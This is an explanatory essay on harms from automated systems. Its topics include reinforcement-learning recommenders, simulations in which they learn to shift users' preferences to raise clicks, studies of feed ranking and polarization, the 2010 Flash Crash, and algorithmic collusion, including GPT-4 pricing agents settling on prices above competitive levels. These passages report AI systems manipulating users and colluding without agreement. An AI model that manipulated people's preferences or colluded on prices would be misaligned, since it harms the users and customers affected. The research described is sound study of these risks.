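YouTube has used reinforcement learning to recommend videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that chooses from millions of videos. It is one of many models that select candidates for a separate model to rank.

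A neural network summarizes the viewer's history as a list of numbers, the state *s*, and gives each video *a* a probability *π*(*a*|*s*) of being recommended. The REINFORCE algorithm raises a video's probability in proportion to the reward that followed it. A video that the viewer didn't click earns no immediate reward. For clicked videos, the algorithm adds up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video gets credit for what the viewer watched afterwards.

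The model has to learn mostly from records of what earlier recommenders showed, which favours whatever they showed most. If *β*(*a*) is how often the old system chose a video and *r*(*a*) is the video's reward, uncorrected training in a simple case leads to these probabilities:

*π*(*a*) = *r*(*a*)*β*(*a*) / Σ *r*(*a*′)*β*(*a*′)

Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that chose the worst item ten times as often as the best. By this formula, the new system would choose the best and worst items equally often, because the best item was worth ten times as much but was chosen a tenth as often. Off-policy correction removes this bias by multiplying each record's influence by *π*/*β*, the new system's probability of showing the item divided by the old system's. If the old system showed a video once in 1,000 times and the new one would show it once in 100,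 each record of it counts ten times as much. With this correction, the simulated system learned to choose the best item.

Very large weights let a few lucky clicks dominate training, so YouTube capped them at about 20. Raising the cap to about 150 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

A further correction allows for the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos at once. It multiplies each update by:

*K*(1 − *π*)^(*K*−1)

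*K* is the number of times the system draws a video for the page. When *K* is 16, a video that has almost no chance of being drawn gets 16 times the usual update. Once its chance in each draw reaches 20%, it is 97% likely to appear on the page, and its update falls to about 0.6 times the usual size. Training can then raise the chances of other good videos.

In live tests, the basic correction nearly tripled the share of proposals for videos that the old system had not favoured. People viewed 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly. Adding the page correction raised viewing time by 0.85%. Both versions in that comparison used reinforcement learning, so the 0.85% does not measure the benefit of planning ahead.

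These corrections account for videos the old system rarely showed, but not fully for changes in the viewers. An exact correction would also account for the different states the new model leads people into. Chen and colleagues left that part out because it made the estimates too erratic. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the *π*/*β* ratios over several steps of a session. According to the paper, differences in how often people reach each state can't be computed in practice, but this method avoids the additional bias that would come from ignoring them.

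The length of the reward period affects how a recommender might learn to manipulate people. Ten hours is long enough to favour a video that starts an evening of binge-watching, but too short to credit a video for a change in someone's politics that increases viewing only months later.

### When short-sighted training is not enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that rewarding a recommender only for the next click does not always prevent it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For instance, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting people better, but also by changing their interests or driving away the people it predicts badly.

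They tested learning programs on a game in which each program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program trained only on the current reward should therefore defect. Programs did so under ordinary training, but often did not under population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and survived, although none had been trained to look ahead. Q-learning, the algorithm that Orseau and Armstrong found safely interruptible, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with *γ*, the weight it gives to future rewards, set to 0.

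Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. They assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic and that people return more often when the top article suits them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The researchers' assumptions guaranteed some drift, but changing the training method increased it even though the stated objective stayed the same.

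Companies do something similar by hand when they test many versions of a model and keep the ones with the best figures. A version that made its test group easier to please would have an advantage, even if its engineers had trained it only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating programs among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each program's influence went to the program that replaced it. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

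### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it would sometimes choose differently in a world where its recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. This test for manipulation does not require attributing an intention to the program.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations to each person, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each time left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but they simplified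 it heavily.

A Q-learning program learned to exploit the loophole. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences could not change in the simulation, and the program showed them what they liked.

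A much simpler program earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the tampering more worrying because the learning program repeatedly settled on it when a comparable alternative was available. In this simulation, a company could also have given up the tampering with little loss of reward.

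They argue that fixes for reward tampering, in which a program alters how its own reward is calculated, mostly don't transfer. Those fixes assume that the hidden quantity the program might alter has no effect on what it observes. In a recommender, that quantity is the person's opinions, which affect their clicks, and a recommender that ignored clicks could not learn. Another option is to reward the program according to a model of the person's original tastes, but someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

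### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to soften that problem by scoring each item against three sets of preferences:

score = *x* · *u*now + *x* · *u*start + *x* · *u*natural

Here *x* describes the item and each *u* describes a set of tastes. *u*now is what the person likes now, and *u*start is what they liked at the start. *u*natural is what they would have come to like if the service had recommended items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

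In the simulation, people's choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, and people tended to adopt tastes they expected the service to satisfy. The table gives the average total value of the items people chose, judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Present tastes | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
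| Planning ahead, three-part score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner achieved the most engagement by pushing people into a narrow range of tastes, where they chose items they would previously have found worthless. The three-part score largely prevented this. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unrestricted planner and 8% lower than with the system that considered only the next choice, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

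Real companies cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated choices. When they used this model for both training and evaluation, it gave the unrestricted planner a combined score of 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked the planner with the three-part score well ahead of the unrestricted one. A company could perhaps use such a model to compare two recommenders, but the model might badly underestimate the harm from either.

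### Russell's claim about predictable people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of that paper, had argued more broadly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that content-selection algorithms increase clicks by making users more predictable as well as by learning what they like. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace their concern about recommenders that plan to his argument.

The simulations support the logic of the claim but cannot show that it describes a real service. Each was set up so that recommendations could change simulated users in ways that increased later clicks or accuracy. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

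Company disclosures do not fill the gap. YouTube's 2018 system planned over hours, and Facebook's points formula added up predicted reactions to individual posts. Evidence that a feed had made people more extreme would not be enough either, because the next-choice system in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues moved people in the same direction as the planner, but less far. A more direct test would randomly assign people to have the recommender or go without it, then check whether a prediction model that is no longer updated gained accuracy faster for the group with the recommender. The main field experiments have instead measured attitudes, feelings and time spent.

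### Experiments on live feeds

Academics working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. One experiment switched people to a chronological feed, another restricted reshared posts and a third showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. This was true of the chronological feed even though it substantially changed the political content people saw.

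There is also evidence of influence from Twitter, now X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues studied what its engagement ranking amplified. According to Stray and colleagues, the study found that users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets the service recommended. This is evidence of immediate reactions and doesn't show whether people's views changed lastingly.

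In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. The extension intercepted posts in batches of 35 before they appeared, identified the political ones and moved those expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. The study measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other, on a 100-point scale. After ten days, showing people more of the hostile posts had widened the gap by about 2 points, and showing them fewer had narrowed it by about the same amount.

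Stray and colleagues used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. Together, the rankings reduced the polarization gap by 1.5 points and a broader index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth, though it is small for any one person.

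The index result was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten planned outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. Chance is a less likely explanation because the result resembles Piccardi's and all five rankings had effects in the same direction. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X, so showing less polarizing content does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with two of the rankings that introduced unfamiliar content.

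While these extensions tested rankings that researchers had designed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change significantly.

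Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Those who turned the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

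Self-selection could also explain part of the difference. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may have been unusual in ways the researchers could not measure. Even so, the experiment supports a narrower worry about feedback, which is that a recommender can change a person's choices and those choices then continue to shape the feed. It does not show that X's algorithm promoted activists to change anyone, since posts in the algorithmic feed also had far more likes and comments.

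*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the loop more directly in a controlled experiment. Rankings that were personalized and rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content.

### Why weeks do not settle years

The Meta experiments are good evidence that switching an established user to a different feed for a few months has little effect on their politics. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of the earlier years of ranking, because everyone in the chronological group still had friends, followed accounts and habits that they had acquired partly through the old feed.

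Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a feed moved people's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month, or about 0.016 over a seven-week experiment. A simple comparison of two groups of 2,500 people can reliably detect only differences several times larger, because chance often produces gaps of up to 0.055. If the drift continued at the same rate for five years, it would reach 0.6 standard deviations, a large change that the experiment would almost certainly have missed.

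But nobody knows whether such effects accumulate. People may adapt and then stop changing, or news and friends may counteract the change. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and suggest that their six-month results are therefore close to the long-run effect. That experience is about how people use a service, and their politics may change more slowly.

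Experiments on individuals also leave out how everyone else would respond. If a platform changed the ranking for all its users, politicians and journalists would have a reason to change what they post, as they did after Facebook's 2018 formula. Friends who became less hostile might share less hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect both responses to strengthen the effect of their rankings, but their experiment could not measure either.

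A better test would randomly assign people to a feed when they open an account, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow, and keep them on it for years. Facebook has maintained a holdout group for two years, so a platform can run a long comparison. It would be much harder for outside researchers, who would have to recruit people who had not yet joined and keep them from changing their feed setting.

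## Crashes and collusion among interacting algorithms

Tests of a single trading program, like experiments on one person's feed, don't show how everyone else will respond, and in a market much of that response comes from other firms' programs. A program can follow its instructions, stay within its limits and still contribute to a crash. Programs can also learn to keep prices high for customers, even if the firms running them never agree to.

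### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in Chicago, in the market for E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were then worth about $55,000 per contract. Two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of their staffs' joint report.

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the markets that day. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set its execution algorithm to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the contracts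 sold in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, they began trading contracts rapidly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.

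All this reselling raised the trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. Suppose that other traders normally exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and that the algorithm sells *s*. If each contract it sells is then resold *k* times within the minute, sales settle at:

*s* = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + *k*)*s*)

*s* is about 990 contracts a minute with no reselling, about 1,640 with four resales, and 90,000 with ten, which is more than the entire order. The real algorithm sold about 2,700 a minute before the exchange stopped trading.

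By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the restart price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

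The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. After the pause, it sold some 40,000 contracts, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. The size and speed of the sale therefore cannot fully explain the fall, which also depended on how many other traders were willing to buy.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, as arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds. As prices dropped, many firms' programs paused automatically, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that market-makers posted because the rules required them to quote some price. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016)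 reports that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below 2:40 levels.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that its markets had "functioned properly" that day. Many parts of the market did work as designed. The algorithm sold at the rate its user had chosen, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and firms' safeguards paused trading programs when prices moved too far.

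### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including which account made it. They measured how high-frequency traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and compared the crash with the three days before it. The relationship did not change significantly as prices fell. On all four days, these traders kept their combined holdings below roughly 4,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their usual habit of selling quickly still added to the pressure when few others were buying.

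In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that on the day of the crash his program kept large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and modified them more than 81,000 times. These orders made up 20–29% of all standing sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

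But Sarao cancelled those orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined order data to the millisecond and found that imbalances so far from the market price were almost unrelated to later price changes. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found the regulators' account consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs reacted to his orders and drove other traders away.

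In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) describes a different weakness, which he studied with Bart Yueshen. Normally, arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in many markets. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same shares began to differ unusually between exchanges, a sign that this connection was failing. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This order of events supports the theory, but a common cause, such as traders' doubts about their data, might explain both the price differences and the crash.

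There is also some doubt about what ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund started arriving late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The marking began shortly after the five-second pause, so either event, or both, could have brought buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence on the delays preliminary.

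The regulators' explanation, that a large, fast sale into a thin market caused the crash, still has the best support. How much the fund's algorithm and the lack of patient buyers each contributed remains uncertain, because nobody can rerun the day with either one changed.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

Individual shares crash or jump far more often, usually too briefly for anyone to intervene. Nanex, a market data company, counted an event whenever a share's price moved by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten steps in the same direction. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports 18,520 such events in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or about a dozen per trading day.

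Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that faster trading can produce a new kind of market behaviour as people lose the ability to intervene. The 2012 version describes an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", marked by crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950 milliseconds.

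Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules instead. They studied 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced about 68% to intermarket sweep orders. An exchange fills a sweep order immediately, without checking whether another exchange has a better price. In return, the trader must send orders to take the best prices displayed elsewhere. But US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so the rest of a large order can be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain elsewhere. In October 2008, a burst of 58 trades, all but one from sweep orders, cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds.

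Other researchers also doubt that programs reacting to each other explain most of these events. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of cases, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 in 2021. Most came soon after the market opened or officially closed, when there are often few standing orders. The gap between buying and selling prices also tended to widen beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of standing orders cause many of the events and that any kind of trader could set one off.

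Henrichs and colleagues had no data on who placed or cancelled the orders, so they could not test directly whether machines were responding to one another. The market was fragile because orders were missing, and programs may well have withdrawn them. The events were too many and too fast for people to have stopped them, but that is weak evidence for a separate all-machine phase, especially if one large order in a thin market is enough to cause such an event.

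### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents can happen even when no one makes a serious mistake. He drew on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and identified two dangerous properties of technological systems. One is complex interactions, which are unexpected sequences of events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

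Perrow argued that some systems, such as nuclear plants, will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both hard to understand and tightly coupled, meaning that a mistake in one part can spread to others before someone can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand, while a university is complicated but a mistake in one department rarely spreads that quickly. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common. Extra safeguards may add to the danger by creating new interactions or making people overconfident. He concluded that the United States should close its nuclear plants.

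Researchers who studied high-reliability organizations were more hopeful. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had few accidents over long periods. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that people in these organizations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations and watch daily operations closely. They also prepare to recover from surprises and, in a crisis, let whoever has the most relevant knowledge make decisions, regardless of rank.

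Both theories have weaknesses. If a tightly coupled system has run safely for decades, Perrow's supporters can always say that its accident has not happened yet. The reliability researchers studied organizations that had already succeeded, most of them public bodies without competitors or shareholders pressing for profit. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) adds that both schools tend to study a plant or organization in isolation, which is a serious limitation when the theories are applied to trading firms.

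### When caution spreads the damage

Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions, including trading firms, exchanges and regulators. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that used machine learning to trade futures. The firm gave them incident reports and other internal documents and let them observe meetings.

In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that connected Tyler Capital's staff in London to its trading system, which was housed beside the exchange's computers near Chicago. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not disable both. The system kept working, but the staff could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading judged their slower manual tool inadequate and used the kill switch, although nothing had gone wrong with the trades. The whole response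 took less than 30 minutes, which is quick for an organization but slow relative to a trading program, since Knight Capital's losses built up in about 45 minutes.

Min and Borch consider Tyler Capital unusually committed to reliability, so the case is better evidence of what a firm can do than of what most firms do. They checked staff accounts against documents and observations, but the firm hoped to set an example for the industry, so it had an interest in looking careful.

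Pausing trading when price data look unreliable can make a market less stable. Trading firms often check the fast data they buy from each exchange against a slower public feed. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's own feeds were about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for some shares the data it sent to the public feed were more than 20 seconds late. A firm that saw the two disagree had good reason to stop trading, because its programs might have been acting on false prices. Many firms stopped, which left fewer buyers. The regulators' staff did not think these pauses played a dominant role, though some later researchers think they mattered more.

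Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 100 shares near the current price, and someone wants to sell 500. If one firm withdraws, the other nine can still buy all 500. If the same data fault triggers safeguards that make seven firms withdraw, the other three buy 300 shares, and the last 200 sell for whatever anyone else will pay, perhaps a cent. Each of the seven may have reduced its own risk by withdrawing, but together they caused the crash that the safeguards were meant to protect them from.

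Min and Borch suggest requiring market-makers to keep quoting prices in difficult conditions. At the time, the London Stock Exchange required its derivatives market-makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam market excused them during extreme volatility. But a stricter duty could force a firm to keep trading on data it doubts, so the rule would need an exception for real faults, such as a broken cable. Regulators would have to determine whether a firm stopped quoting because of a fault or to avoid losses.

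Loosening the links between markets may not help either, because the links that carry a fault from one market to another also bring in buyers. Arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares, as Perrow's theory would predict, but Menkveld's evidence suggests that prices crashed partly because arbitrage then broke down.

### Collusion without an agreement

Interacting programs can also harm customers even when markets are stable. Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on high prices, but it is much less effective against tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same.

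Tacit collusion usually depends on the threat of retaliation. Suppose two shops each earn $30 a day when both charge a high price, and $20 when they compete. If one undercuts the other, it earns $40 that day. If the rival responds with two days of low prices, the undercutter loses $10 on each. If it discounts each later day by 5%, those losses are worth about $18.53 today, more than the extra $10 it gained. Undercutting pays only if the rival doesn't retaliate or the shop cares very little about the future.

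Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could discover such threats on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), they simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, the method that Orseau and Armstrong studied for interruptible robots. In each period, each program saw the prices from the previous period and chose one of 15 new ones. It then updated its estimate of that choice's value:

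new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · [*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the set of previous prices, *a* the price chosen and *r* the profit. The learning rate *α* sets how much the latest result counts, and *γ* sets how much future profit counts. Suppose a program's estimate for a high price is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the estimate for its best next choice is 6. With *α* at 0.15 and *γ* at 0.95, the new estimate for the high price is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7), or 5.15. Because the estimate has risen, the program is more likely to choose the high price again.

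The programs tried prices at random at first and did so less and less over time. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index of profit gain:

Δ = (*π* − *π*competitive) / (*π*monopoly − *π*competitive)

The index, Δ, is 0 if average profit, *π*, is what the sellers would earn by competing, and 1 if it is what they would earn under a monopoly. If the two shops would each earn $20 by competing and $30 under a monopoly, and they actually average $28, Δ is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20), or 0.8.

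With two sellers, the profit gain was typically between 70% and 90%. It was lower with more sellers but still above half with four. These high profits might have meant only that the programs had failed to learn that a lower price would earn more, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The result showed that the programs had learned something like the threat between the two shops: the other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices over the next several periods.

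### Evidence from petrol stations

German petrol stations offer some evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and they must report every price change to the authorities. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied the software's effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals.

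In the 2020 version, stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with just two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so this pattern suggests that competition weakened. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with programs slowly learning to collude.

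The evidence is still indirect, because Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software and some stations may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. A fixed rule that quickly matches any price cut could also discourage competition, even with no learning involved. The effect on customers would be much the same, but a regulator would need to know which kind of program to look for.

### Two routes to collusion among traders

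Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the same question in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulations, several Q-learning programs have private information about what an asset is worth. Other participants, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. Large orders from the informed programs push the price towards the asset's true value, leaving less profit for all of them. Collusion in this setting therefore means that each program trades cautiously so that they earn more as a group.

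When there is little noise and prices are not very efficient, an unusual price probably means a rival has traded aggressively. The programs learn to respond by trading aggressively themselves, and the threat of this response keeps them all trading cautiously. The basic mechanism is the same as in the simulated price competition, except that these programs track the market price and cannot see one another's orders.

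When noise is high, the programs cannot reliably detect aggressive trading, but they can still collude because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8. A program that estimates the large order at 3 after bad luck stops placing large orders and never discovers its mistake, whereas one that estimates it at 17 after good luck keeps placing them and soon corrects the estimate. Because only underestimates persist and noise affects large orders more, the programs tend to settle on small ones.

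Dou and colleagues call the two routes artificial intelligence and "artificial stupidity". The distinction matters for enforcement because an investigator who looked for signs of retaliation in a noisy market might find none, even if every program was earning more than it would under competition. The programs would also make prices less informative for everyone else, since less of the programs' information would reach the market.

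### How realistic the simulations are

In a representative case, the programs in the study by Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle. That would be more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about ten days at one a second. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), argue that such slow learning makes basic Q-learning an unlikely way for real firms to collude.

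The result also depends on the program's design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when a program also estimated what it would have earned from prices it had not chosen. A competent firm might well include such estimates, since it usually knows that a lower price would have sold more.

Calvano and colleagues reply that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. This would remove most of the delay, but the programs would face rivals they had not trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that collusion consistently broke down in this situation. Collusion became more durable when they restricted the programs' strategies, which stopped the programs from adapting too closely to one rival. Firms that bought similar, simple software might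 therefore be more likely to collude than firms that each built their own.

Language models largely remove the objection about time, because they have learned a great deal about business before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 a pricing task similar to the one in the Q-learning study, and pairs of the model's agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions considerably affected how high prices went. A firm could therefore encourage collusion without meaning to, and a check of its instructions might not reveal the problem.

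### Language models as traders

Experiments that let language models trade have so far produced less dramatic results. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated share market with an order book and assigned the models strategies such as market-making, looking for undervalued shares and following recent price trends. The models followed their instructions consistently. The market produced some realistic price discovery, but also bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could make many agents act alike and destabilize prices.

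Thomas Henning, Siddhartha Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a classic laboratory market. Human traders in this market regularly bid an asset's price far too high before it crashes, even though they know what the asset is worth. The language models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's did.

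The agents' steadiness is reassuring for a market where the asset's value is known and there are no surprises. Their lack of variety is more worrying, because if agents like those Robinhood offers all sold at once, there might be few traders with a different view left to buy.

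## People supervising automated systems

Many companies rely on a person to notice when an automated system goes wrong and take over. Control-room operators do this in refineries, pilots do it in airliners, and some Robinhood customers do it when they approve each trade an AI agent proposes. The job is harder than it looks because they spend most of their time watching a machine that is working properly.

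### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable still leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. These tasks are often rare and difficult, and automation takes away the everyday practice that would prepare people for them.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the temperature swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when the controller fails. Strange readings are then hard to interpret because they could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy corrections.

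Operators who take over suddenly also don't know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators don't have that time in an emergency.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more variables than they can. At most, they can judge whether the results look acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the same judgement may not be good enough to check the computer's results.

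A controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the insulation around a heated tank is failing. The controller holds the temperature at 80 degrees by opening the steam valve wider each day, so the temperature display looks normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to do their own monitoring of unusual changes.

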